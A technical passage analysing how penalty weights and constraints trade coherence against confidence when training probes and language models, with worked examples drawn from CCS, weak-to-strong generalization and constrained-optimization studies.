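The squashing function that turns scores into credences is one limit on d. Scores of 1 and −1 become credences of 0.73 and 0.27, so d is 0.23. Scores of 5 and 3 are just as far apart, but they become 0.993 and 0.953, so d is only 0.02. This is why Fry and colleagues' loss penalizes midpoints far from zero, which would put both scores on the same flat end of the curve. They consider the tradeoff between separation and midpoint an artifact of the squashing function and suggest no longer reading the probe's outputs as probabilities.

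Trained probes can also do much worse than the frontier. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the CCS loss on test pairs for two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, with ten random seeds. He found that it was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss from answering 0.4 to everything. No separation in the table has a best total above 0.2, so these probes must have had credences that were both extreme and contradictory. A pair with both credences near 0 has a loss of about 1, and a pair with both near 1 has a loss of about 2. If a fifth of the pairs had both credences near 0, the average loss would reach 0.2 even if all the others scored perfectly.

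Roger found that accuracy stayed high despite this. The probe was usually more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one, so the average still favoured the right answer. Removing weight decay, a mild penalty that keeps the probe's weights small and its credences less extreme, made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. A member of the CCS team replied in the comments that the gap between training and test pairs matters less for an unsupervised method, since developers could train it on the questions they want answered. That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it leaves open whether a low loss on the training pairs means that the probe has found something truth-like, which is how people had read the original result.

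### Confidence against accuracy on one question

Many objectives avoid the first conflict altogether by setting the credence in the negation to 1 − p, which fixes t at 0.5. The remaining choice is how far p should move from the base credence q, the credence the model held before this training. The simplest objective combines a squared anchor with a squared confidence reward:

loss = (p − q)² − λ(p − 0.5)²

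Here λ is the penalty weight on confidence. The anchor has a direct meaning if base credences are calibrated, so that statements with a base credence of 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time. The expected squared error is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can reduce the first part only by learning something new about the question. The second part is the anchor, which equals the accuracy the model loses by moving away from its earlier beliefs.

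For a question with q = 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.24 if the model keeps its answer of 0.6, 0.25 if it hedges to 0.5, and 0.40 if it commits to 1. Hedging adds 0.01 to the error, and committing adds 0.16. At q = 0.9, hedging adds 0.16 and committing adds 0.01. The two increases are equal at q = 0.75, so a calibrated model that is less than 75% sure does worse by claiming certainty than by answering 0.5.

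For λ below 1, setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

p − 0.5 = (q − 0.5) / (1 − λ)

until p reaches 0 or 1 and stops there. With λ = 0.5, training doubles every credence's distance from 0.5, so 0.6 becomes 0.7. A credence of 0.75 becomes 1.

The designer's choice of λ sets the largest chance of error at which the model commits fully. For q above 0.5, p reaches 1 when 1 − q, the base chance of error, is at most λ/2. With a weight of 0.2, the model assigns full certainty wherever it originally gave no more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A weight of 0.5 raises this threshold to 25%.

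To see the resulting curve, suppose a calibrated model has 300 questions, with 100 each at base credences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9.

| λ | Trained credences | Average distance from 0.5 | Wrong answers given with certainty | Average squared error | On the correct side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.173 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.63, 0.81, 1 | 0.31 | 10 | 0.177 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.70, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 35 | 0.200 | 75% |
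| 0.8 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 75 | 0.250 | 75% |

The first increase in confidence adds little squared error, and later ones add more. At λ = 0.8 the average squared error is 0.25, the same as for a model that answers 0.5 to everything. The share of answers on the correct side stays at 75% throughout, so a designer who tracks only this percentage won't notice the added error. Checking coherence won't reveal it either, since the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1 at every setting.

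The error-tolerance reading holds only if the base credences are calibrated, and checking that requires labels. Suppose the model answered only 70 of the 100 questions with a base credence of 0.9 correctly. With λ = 0.2, it would still claim certainty on all 100 and be wrong on 30, three times as many as the designer accepted. The encoder probe from the previous section, which was confident but almost random, shows that outputs can be this poorly calibrated.

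The model also assumes that each credence can change independently. In a neural network, credences share parameters, so pushing one toward 0 or 1 can move others across 0.5, which also changes the percentage correct.

### More than two possible answers

The same calculation extends to questions with n possible answers once we have a measure of distance from maximal uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from U, now the uniform distribution over the n answers, gives

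KL(p ‖ U) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1/n)) = ln n − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of p in natural logarithms. Since ln n is a constant, penalizing entropy and rewarding distance from the uniform distribution are the same thing. The distance is 0 when all answers are equally probable and ln n when one answer has all the probability.

With KL divergence as the anchor too, the objective is to minimize

KL(p ‖ q) − λ KL(p ‖ U)

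For λ below 1, the solution raises each base probability to the power 1/(1 − λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is called sharpening, because it moves probability onto the answers that are already most probable. With base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, λ = 0.5 gives an exponent of 2 and new probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Raising λ to 0.8 gives an exponent of 5 and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, whereas the squared version already puts all the probability on one answer at that weight.

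In this version no answer reaches certainty before λ = 1, so λ/2 is no longer an exact cut-off. The factor 1/(1 − λ) now multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the distance from 0.5. Any positive λ still makes a calibrated model overconfident on every question where the base probabilities are unequal.

### Which points a fixed weight can reach

Both models add two terms with a fixed weight. Pres and colleagues do the same in the soft version of their proposal, which adds λ times a consistency score to an ordinary training objective. Trying every λ will find points from all parts of the Pareto frontier only if the frontier is convex. Das and Dennis (1997) explain why geometrically in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*.

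On a graph with one loss on each axis, better outcomes lie down and to the left. Outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Minimizing the total means sliding this line down and to the left until it is about to leave the region of possible outcomes. If the frontier, the lower-left edge of that region, bows toward the origin, the last point of contact moves smoothly along it as the weight changes. If the frontier bows the other way, the last point of contact is at one end or the other, never in the middle, whatever the weight.

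The frontier for the contrast pair bows toward the origin, so every point on it is the best point for some weight. The frontier for a single question does too, as long as q differs from 0.5. At q = 0.5 the anchor and the confidence reward are the same quantity, and the loss is simply

(1 − λ)(p − 0.5)²

The frontier is now a straight line. The best answer is 0.5 (a full hedge) for every λ below 1, and either 0 or 1 (a full guess) for every λ above 1. At λ = 1, all credences are equally good. A designer who raises λ gradually will therefore see the best answer jump from a full hedge to a full guess.

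A question that starts very close to 0.5 changes almost as abruptly. With q = 0.51, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.52, 0.9 gives 0.6, 0.95 gives 0.7, and 0.98 gives 1. Most of the change happens at weights above 0.9. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter, lists the uneven spacing of frontier points produced by evenly spaced weights as a general drawback of the method.

Replacing the squared reward with an entropy penalty in bits makes the frontier concave. The loss at q = 0.5 is then (p − 0.5)² + λH(p). A credence of 0.75 has an anchor loss of 0.0625 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. At the same anchor loss, the straight line between the two ends of the frontier (0.5 and certainty) is at 0.75 bits. The credence of 0.75 lies above that line, so no weight λ makes it the best answer. Minimizing the anchor loss under a cap on entropy would reach it.

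The best answer under this loss switches from 0.5 to certainty at λ = 0.25, but small movements away from 0.5 still raise the loss until λ reaches about 0.35. Between these two weights, training that starts at 0.5 stays there and training that starts near certainty ends in certainty, so two runs with the same weight can end at opposite extremes. Neither result shows where the frontier lies between those extremes.

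### A frontier that a real network could not trace

This problem has appeared in actual training, with a different pair of objectives. The information bottleneck method compresses an input while keeping whatever predicts its label. Its objective rewards information about the label and subtracts a penalty, β, for each unit of information about the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the case where the input fully determines the label, as in most image classification.

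The frontier then consists of two straight segments that meet at a corner. Each additional unit of information about the input supplies one unit about the label until the corner, after which it supplies none. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 selects the same point, the corner, where the compressed version keeps the label and discards everything else.

Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, at many values of β. They found only three optimal outcomes: no compression, the corner, and a collapse in which the compressed version held no information. By their theory, the collapse should have happened at β = 1, but in training it happened at about 0.45, which they attributed to practical details of the optimization. They reached points in between by squaring the compression term.

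They also showed that nearly straight frontiers cause almost the same problem, with all the solutions bunched close to one corner. This makes the example relevant to confidence terms, because the frontier between hedging and guessing is nearly straight for questions on which the model is close to 50-50. The early collapse suggests that designers shouldn't rely heavily on a calculated threshold for λ either.

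A compressed version can be on the frontier and still be worthless, like the equal-weight forecaster in the stock-return test. For example, a version that copies the correct label with some fixed probability and otherwise outputs a constant is optimal all along the rising segment, although it captures nothing interesting about the images.

### Measured curves

It is hard to find experiments that vary the weight on a coherence or confidence term over a wide range and plot coherence against accuracy or entropy at each setting. The closest published results each give two or three points or follow a single setting over time.

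For probes, Fry and colleagues report accuracy at two settings of the weight that balances separation against midpoint in their loss. Average accuracy was 71.8% at a setting that gives probes similar to those from CCS, and 75.6% at the setting they chose using labels. Most of the difference came from DeBERTa, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 87.4%. On UnifiedQA's decoder, it fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. The CCS-like setting therefore didn't give the best average accuracy on these models, but two settings aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve between or beyond them.

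*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) tracks consistency and entropy as models are trained to give the same answer in different languages. Consistency between languages rose steadily during training, and the paper describes the entropy of the model's outputs as "steadily regularized." The points on these curves are stages of training toward one outcome, so they don't show how much entropy a designer would have to accept for a given level of consistency.

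*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of consistency against accuracy. It studies MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, the original model was 84.2% accurate and changed its answer 14.6% of the time when the question was rephrased. Sadanandan and Behzadan first fine-tuned it with a penalty only on differences between its answers to the two phrasings. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. Checking paraphrases can't detect this failure, but checking negations would, because the model would also answer "Yes" to the opposite question.

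They then added λ times an ordinary loss on the correct answers. The share of changed answers fell to 4.4%, and accuracy was 82.3%. The drop in accuracy was three questions out of 158 and was not statistically significant. On a second set of 250 questions, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% while accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. These results suggest that the model could become much more consistent with little or no drop in accuracy, and that the drop became severe only when consistency was the whole objective.

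Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured the margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its average change under rephrasing fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Hedging alone could cause such a fall, because halving every margin also halves the differences between them. But uniform shrinking leaves every margin on the same side of zero, so it can't explain why fewer answers changed, and at least part of the improvement was real. The labels discouraged hedging, as a confidence term does in label-free training, but they also specified which answers the model should be confident in. The experiment therefore shows what a model loses by becoming more consistent when correct answers are available, but gives little evidence of what it loses by staying confident when they aren't.

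## How are the weights chosen without labels?

A penalty weight on confidence effectively sets how much error to tolerate, so to choose it well a designer has to know how often the model's guesses are right, which requires labels. Training provides a loss without labels, but the lowest loss doesn't indicate which weight is best.

With weight w on the confidence term, the CCS loss is C + wK. K is never negative, so lowering w never raises the loss. A designer who picked the w with the lowest loss would therefore choose w = 0, where answering 0.5 to everything gives a loss of zero. The single-question objective from the previous section has the opposite problem. It subtracts λ times the confidence reward, so the same rule would pick the largest λ available. Both results follow from the sign in front of the term and would be the same on any data.

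Burns and colleagues gave the two CCS terms equal weight instead of tuning them. They used the unlabeled loss only to compare outcomes of the same objective, which is more defensible. They used it to choose which of ten runs to keep and, for models with both an encoder and a decoder, which half to probe. For UnifiedQA they chose the encoder because its loss was generally lower, and reached 82.1% accuracy. When Fry and colleagues tested CCS on five datasets with a version of UnifiedQA, the encoder averaged 68.6% and the decoder 83.1%. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that Burns and colleagues picked the worse half. But the gap is large, and confidence would have been a bad guide to it, because the confident but almost random encoder probe described earlier came from BoolQ, one of these five datasets.

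### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry and colleagues' replacement for the CCS loss makes the weight explicit:

L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here θ has a length of 1, and x⁺ and x⁻ are again the normalized activations of a pair.

σ_d² = the average of [θ · (x⁺ − x⁻)]²

σ_m² = the average of [θ · (x⁺ + x⁻)]²

Normalization gives the activations a mean of zero, so both averages are variances. The first measures how far apart the two members of a pair lie along the direction. The second is four times the variance of their midpoint. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the loss only rewards separation, and the best direction is the top principal component of the differences. Near 1, the loss mostly penalizes midpoints far from zero. For any fixed direction, raising λ raises the loss, so choosing λ to minimize the loss would always give λ = 0.

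Fry and colleagues chose λ in two ways. The first, which needs no labels, matched the directions of 20 trained CCS probes as closely as possible and gave a λ of at least 0.9 in every case. The second maximized accuracy on 600 labeled training questions for each combination of model and dataset, by trying eleven values of λ and then eleven more around the best one. These two methods produced the averages of 71.8% and 75.6% given earlier. The table shows five of the twenty combinations.

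| Model and dataset | λ matched to CCS | Accuracy | λ tuned with labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, film reviews | 0.99 | 92.3% | 0 | 92.0% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 0.98 | 51.7% | 0 | 78.3% |
| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 0.95 | 96.3% | 0.79 | 96.3% |
| DeBERTa, film reviews | 0.99 | 95.0% | 0.99 | 94.8% |
| DeBERTa, news topics | 0.99 | 50.0% | 0 | 82.5% |

In most of the twenty combinations of model and dataset, λ hardly matters. More than three quarters of the average gain from tuning comes from two combinations, BoolQ on the encoder and news topics on DeBERTa, where the wrong λ makes the probe no better than guessing. The tuned values also don't transfer between models. On news topics, the best λ was 0 for DeBERTa but 0.98 for the UnifiedQA encoder.

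A designer with no labels could fix λ at 0. The principal-component method, which is effectively the same, averaged 73.1% in these tests, two points better than CCS. In the original CCS tests it was about a point worse, so it is a reasonable default but not clearly better than CCS.

### The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

The best-known success for a confidence term in language models comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI. A small "weak" model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new questions, with some mistakes. A larger "strong" model trains on those labels. This setup is an analogy for people supervising models more capable than they are. The paper measures success by the performance gap recovered, which is 0% if the strong model only equals its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

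A strong model that imitates its supervisor too well also copies the mistakes. The auxiliary confidence loss is meant to prevent this:

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting one set of probabilities to another. The strong model's credence is f, the weak model's is w, and h is f rounded to 0 or 1. The first term pulls f toward the weak labels, and the second uses h as a hard pseudo-label, recomputed at every step. The whole loss is equivalent to training on the single target (1 − α)w + αh.

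In this form, α sets how far the target moves from the weak label toward the strong model's rounded answer, h. Suppose the weak model gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and the strong model rates it more likely true than false, so h is 1. With α = 0.25 the target is 0.475, just on the weak model's side of 0.5. With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.825. When α is 0.5 or higher, no weak label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from h. Weak labels can still change h indirectly, through what the strong model learns from other questions.

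The paper used a maximum α of 0.75 for the largest strong models and 0.5 for the rest, and raised it linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training. Weak labels therefore dominate early, when the strong model's own answers on the task are not yet very informative. The cutoff for rounding was set so that exactly half of each batch of questions fell above it, rather than fixed at 0.5. This keeps the objective from rewarding the model for giving every question the same answer, but it assumes that half the answers are "true". That assumption held because the researchers had used the correct labels to balance the datasets.

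Across 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller strong models, and on some datasets it did not help or lowered accuracy. An entropy penalty and the squared distance from 0.5 also helped in early tests on probes, but they generally did less well than the rounded version when the whole model was trained. These alternatives were not carefully tuned.

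The weights came from tuning on smaller models and eight of the datasets. Tuning didn't use most of the datasets or the full GPT-4 model, so these settings transferred better than Fry and colleagues' λ did. Later papers have mostly borrowed or adjusted them. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) uses 0.5 for medium models and 0.75 for large ones, with the same 20% warm-up. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lowered α to 0.2 because its batches were small, and saw only a slight improvement. Small batches are a problem for this loss because the midpoint of a handful of answers is a noisy cutoff.

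EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, tested the loss with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, at α = 0.5. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI points out that the original paper also found little effect at roughly this size, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the large gain with the largest models.

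### Selection rules that use only unlabeled data

Researchers in domain adaptation have worked on this problem for longer. They train a classifier on labeled data of one kind, such as photographs, for use on unlabeled data of another kind, such as drawings, and must choose settings without labels for the drawings.

One rule is to choose the setting whose answers have the lowest entropy. *Rethinking Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) objects that this can fail when the classifier is confidently wrong, which it describes as common in practice. The rule is also circular when used to choose the weight of a confidence term, because a larger weight lowers entropy whether or not the answers improve. Saito, Kim and colleagues tested the criteria then in use in *Tune it the Right Way* (2021) and found them not very effective. Their alternative measures whether the classifier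 places examples in dense clusters, but someone must still choose its temperature setting.

Two newer rules appear in *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026). InfoMax favors models that are confident on each question but give varied answers across questions. Its score is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the answers. This can rank confident guessing above accuracy, as the three respondents from the first section show. If half the correct answers are "yes", the respondent who always says 0.5 scores 0 bits, as it should. But the coin-flipper who says 0.99 or 0.01 at random scores 0.92 bits, while the respondent who says 0.9 or 0.1 and is right nine times in ten scores only 0.53. The other rule, ensemble-based validation, picks the model that agrees best with the consensus of all the candidates. It rejects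 unusual runs, but if most settings lead to the same mistake, it favors models that make that mistake.

*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) ranks every setting on seven criteria that don't require labels and chooses the one with the best average rank. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *AgentSSL* on six image datasets, each with two amounts of labeled training data. Among established methods and settings, the rule's choice was 1.7 to 42.7 percentage points less accurate than the best available candidate, and the loss exceeded nine points in seven of the twelve cases. They also warn that generating more candidates can widen the gap between the best one and the one chosen. A designer who tries many values of λ without a reliable way to compare them has the same problem.

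Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) offer a more promising rule for language models in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*. They wanted a probe that predicts when a model will be wrong, but assumed they had only easy questions, which the model nearly always gets right. They therefore damaged a copy of the model, either with random noise or by making it unlearn some material, and trained the probe on the copy. They chose the amount of damage that made the probe's predictions on easy questions vary most, and found that this variance correlated well with performance. The coin-flipper would also do well on this measure, but the measure is tied to accuracy here because these probes, unlike CCS probes, were trained on questions with known answers.

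Some published results for label-free methods were also selected using labels. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that every competing method in its comparison had reported its best accuracy as measured against the true labels. Such figures show what a method could achieve if someone knew which run to keep.

### What a few labels cost and buy

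The obvious remedy is to label some questions and use them only to choose the weight. How many this takes depends on the size of the difference. To tell the 71.1% average of CCS from the 75.6% of the label-tuned loss, with n separate questions for each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.711 × 0.289 + 0.756 × 0.244) / n] ≈ 0.62 / √n

Two standard errors equal 4.5 points when n is about 770. Even then, a true difference of 4.5 points would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many questions. Testing both settings on the same questions takes far fewer. If the two probes disagree on only a tenth of the questions, about 190 are enough for two standard errors to equal 4.5 points.

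Severe failures are far easier to detect. For BoolQ on the encoder, where changing λ can raise accuracy from 51.7% to 78.3%, the same formula gives about 24 questions per setting. Since most of the gain from tuning came from two such cases, tuning with a few dozen labels per dataset could plausibly have achieved much of that gain.

But a designer who has labels could also train on them. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) raises this objection, and Fry and colleagues' results support it. Their probes trained on labels averaged 86.7%, eleven points more than the probes whose λ they tuned with labels. Lin and colleagues compared using labels for selection and for training, with the total number of labels fixed. Using half the labels for selection, with the questions picked at random, gained 26 and 10 points on the two datasets where unlabeled criteria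 had failed badly. It lost between 1 and 6 points on the other four, and a designer would also need labels to find out which kind of dataset they have.

The case for selection is stronger when the model contains information its judges lack. A probe trained on people's labels may learn their mistakes. Selection has much less room to do this because it chooses only a single number.

Small labeled sets can mislead too. In another part of Lin and colleagues' study, coding agents wrote their own learning programs and scored them on a few held-out labels. The program that scored highest on those labels was up to 47 points worse than the best one the agents had written.

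A larger model can act as a judge and supply extra labels cheaply. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) warns that relying on the judge alone can select the wrong setting, and combines many judged examples with a few correctly labeled ones. In the simplest version, the designer corrects the judge's estimate of the model's accuracy by the judge's average error on the labeled examples. For a model that is about 75% accurate, this cuts the number of correct labels needed nearly in half if the judge is wrong on 10% of questions, but saves none if it is wrong on 20%.

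Another option is to use questions whose answers are known by construction, such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", which a program can generate in any quantity. However, the best weight for arithmetic may be wrong for history or medicine. Fry and colleagues' λ did not transfer from film reviews to news topics, even on the same model.

Stopping training early limits how far a model moves from its starting point, so it has some of the same effect as a smaller weight, but someone has to choose when to stop. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stopping plain training at the best point according to correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Using the weak labels to choose that point gained only about 5. With the confidence loss, stopping by correct labels beat stopping by weak ones by about 5 points for large gaps between the models, down from 15 without that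 loss, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. In label-free reinforcement learning, this kind of tuning tends to delay collapse without preventing it. Methods that adjust the weight during training still need someone to choose a target level of confidence or consistency.

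## Does a constraint work better than a fixed penalty weight?

A designer who wants every credence to be at least 0.2 away from 0.5 can search for a penalty weight that produces this, or state the requirement as a constraint and let the training program find the weight. Constrained training can reach outcomes that no fixed weight reaches, and a bound is easier to interpret than a weight. But the designer still has to choose the bound, and without labels this is about as hard as choosing the weight.

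### The two formulations

With C as the coherence loss and K as the confidence loss again, the fixed-weight version is

minimize C + λK

The constrained version replaces λ with a bound on one of the two losses:

minimize C subject to K ≤ k

minimize K subject to C ≤ ε

Under a bound on K, the model only has to become as confident as the bound requires. If C is bounded instead, training keeps pushing for more confidence, so a probe that can fully separate a statement from its negation will always assign 1 to one and 0 to the other. A designer who bounds only coherence therefore also needs an anchor.

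A bound is easier to interpret than a penalty weight because it has the same units as the quantity it limits. In CCS, where C is a squared gap, a bound of ε = 0.01 means that the sum of the two credences can differ from 1 by at most 0.1. Equal weights on the two CCS terms don't set such a limit, because how far the sum is from 1 then depends on how well the probe separates the pair.

### How the Lagrangian method works

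The standard way to train a neural network under a constraint is the Lagrangian method. Let f be the loss to minimize and g the violation, which is positive when the model breaks the constraint and zero or negative when it satisfies it. The Lagrangian is

f + λg

Here λ, the multiplier, takes the place of the penalty weight, but it changes during training. It usually starts at zero, and each training step then has two parts:

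1. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + ηg), where η is a step size.
2. Take an ordinary gradient descent step on f + λg, with λ held at its new value.

The multiplier grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks while the model more than satisfies it. The projection step replaces a negative multiplier with zero, because a negative multiplier would push the model back toward violating the constraint. Setting η to zero recovers training with a fixed weight (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*).

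The method tends to oscillate. The multiplier keeps growing until the model first satisfies the constraint, by which time it is often too large. The model then overshoots, the multiplier falls too far, and the violation returns. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, compare two remedies:

- Damping adds ω × (current violation − previous violation) to the multiplier update. When the violation is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the multiplier's growth.
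- The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the squared violation. The model then takes its step as if the multiplier were λ + ρg (or zero, if that is negative), where ρ sets the strength of the extra penalty.

They proved that for equality constraints the two remedies produce exactly the same sequence of models when ω = ρ and the starting multipliers match. For inequality constraints, such as a floor on confidence, the sequences differ but both can settle at the same solutions. Both results assume one model update per multiplier update.

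### A question with a base credence of 0.5

Suppose a question has a base credence of 0.5, the anchor loss is (p − 0.5)², and p must be at least 0.2 away from 0.5. No fixed weight on the squared confidence reward can make p = 0.7 the unique optimum, because the frontier is a straight line.

Squaring both sides of the requirement gives the violation g = 0.04 − (p − 0.5)². The Lagrangian is then

(p − 0.5)² + λ[0.04 − (p − 0.5)²] = (1 − λ)(p − 0.5)² + 0.04λ

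At p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 the violation is zero, so the multiplier λ stops changing. The slope with respect to p is 2(1 − λ)(p − 0.5), which is zero at those points only if λ = 1. The constrained solution is therefore p = 0.3 or p = 0.7 with λ = 1, and which one training reaches depends on which side of 0.5 it starts. If it starts at exactly 0.5, the slope is zero for any λ, so the credence never moves and λ grows forever.

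The plain Lagrangian method doesn't find this solution because λ keeps overshooting 1. The credence moves toward 0.5 when λ is below 1 and away from 0.5 when λ is above 1. If training starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 0, with small steps and a multiplier step size 100 times the model's, the equations give an endless cycle in which λ swings between 0 and 2 and p between about 0.61 and 0.81.

With an augmented term, the swings shrink and training settles at p = 0.7 and λ = 1. In this example, a strength ρ of 50 or more removes the oscillation around the solution. But at ρ = 5,000, the loss curves 100 times as sharply at the solution as it does at ρ = 50, so training needs steps about 100 times smaller to remain stable.

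A different confidence term would also have solved this problem. If the reward is the plain distance from 0.5, not its square, the loss is

(p − 0.5)² − λ × abs(p − 0.5)

and a fixed weight of 0.4 gives exactly 0.3 or 0.7. The advantage of the constraint is that the designer doesn't need to know this. The bound is 0.2 with either formula, and the multiplier goes to 1 or 0.4 as required.

### A floor for every question or for the average

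Requiring a minimum confidence on each question forces the model to guess wherever it has no information favoring either side. In that case, answering 0.7 instead of 0.5 meets the requirement but adds 0.04 to the expected squared error.

A floor on average confidence can avoid this problem. Suppose a calibrated model has credences on 400 questions, 100 each at base credences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The table compares three constraints. Under each one, the credences are adjusted to minimize their average squared distance from the base credences. For a fair comparison, the two average floors are set at the levels that the per-question floor reaches.

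| Constraint | Trained credences | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Every question at least 0.2 from 0.5 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.0125 |
| Average distance at least 0.2625 | 0.575, 0.675, 0.825, 0.975 | 0.0056 |
| Average squared distance at least 0.0756 | 0.50, 0.61, 0.79, 0.96 | 0.0011 |

A floor on the average squared distance adds about a tenth as much error as the per-question floor. The solution multiplies every distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the strongest beliefs move most and the 50–50 questions stay where they are. As the floor rises, the questions at 0.9 reach certainty first, then those at 0.75, then those at 0.6. The model has to guess on the 50–50 questions only when the floor exceeds 0.1875, the point at which all the others are already at certainty.

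A floor on the plain average distance adds the same amount to every distance, 0.075 in this case, so it still pushes the 50–50 questions to 0.575 or 0.425. Plain distance made a fixed weight work for a single question, but it is the worse choice when the floor covers many questions.

### The case for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue that developers should use constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and they raise three objections to fixed penalties.

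Their first objection is that a fixed weight may be unable to reach the constrained solution. They illustrate this by minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a set level. The best permitted x is the one where sin x equals that level, but every fixed weight, including the correct Lagrange multiplier, gives an endpoint, 0 or π/2. A damped Lagrangian method found the right answer at all eight levels they tested. Without damping, it oscillated or got stuck at an endpoint.

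The second objection is that a fixed weight takes a lot of work to tune. A weight has no meaning by itself, its effect is hard to predict, and a value that works on one task may fail on another. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They searched for a fixed weight by repeatedly halving the search range and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of 50%.

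This example is weaker than it looks. The sixth run already met the requirement, with 46.9% of connections in use. Ramirez and colleagues kept going because they thought an unnecessarily sparse network could be less accurate, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including one that used only 25% of the connections.

Their other experiment is closer to a confidence constraint. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier:

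| Method | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Fixed weight of 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| Lagrangian, 15 of the 20 step sizes | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the fixed weights hit 70%, while the Lagrangian method missed it only at the five smallest step sizes, where the multiplier changed too slowly. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight. This seems likely, since the multiplier ended at 1.83 and the plain method converged without damping. The experiment is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it doesn't rule out that some fixed weight would have worked.

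The third objection is about accountability. A developer who lowers a penalty weight can describe the change as routine tuning, even if it relaxes a safety or fairness requirement. To relax a constraint, the developer has to change a published number that others can check against the trained model. Using a constraint added only about 5% more computation in the probability experiment and under 2% in the digit experiment.

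How far this argument applies depends on whether the quantity is a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better, particularly when there is no clear threshold. Coherence has a natural threshold, because credences are coherent exactly when they satisfy the laws of probability. There is no such threshold for confidence, since a model with no information about a question should be allowed to output 0.5. The case for a constraint is therefore much stronger for coherence than for confidence.

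An even simpler option is sometimes to build coherence into the model, so that no training step can violate it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend doing this with any requirement where the structure allows it. For example, if a model's credence in a statement is p, its credence in the negation can be set to 1 − p. A model could keep its credences coherent over any set of statements by assigning probabilities to consistent worlds and, for each statement, adding up the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. But 30 unrelated statements already have more than a billion such worlds.

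### Tuned weights and missing guarantees

Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, gives some reason to doubt that complex alternatives to fixed weights are worth the extra effort. The tasks compete for the network's capacity, and researchers have proposed many algorithms that adjust the balance between them during training.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of these algorithms with adding up the losses, each with a weight of 1. On image classification and reinforcement learning tasks, no algorithm consistently beat the plain sum when the sum was trained with ordinary regularization, such as stopping training early. They suggest that the algorithms had been helping mainly by reducing overfitting.

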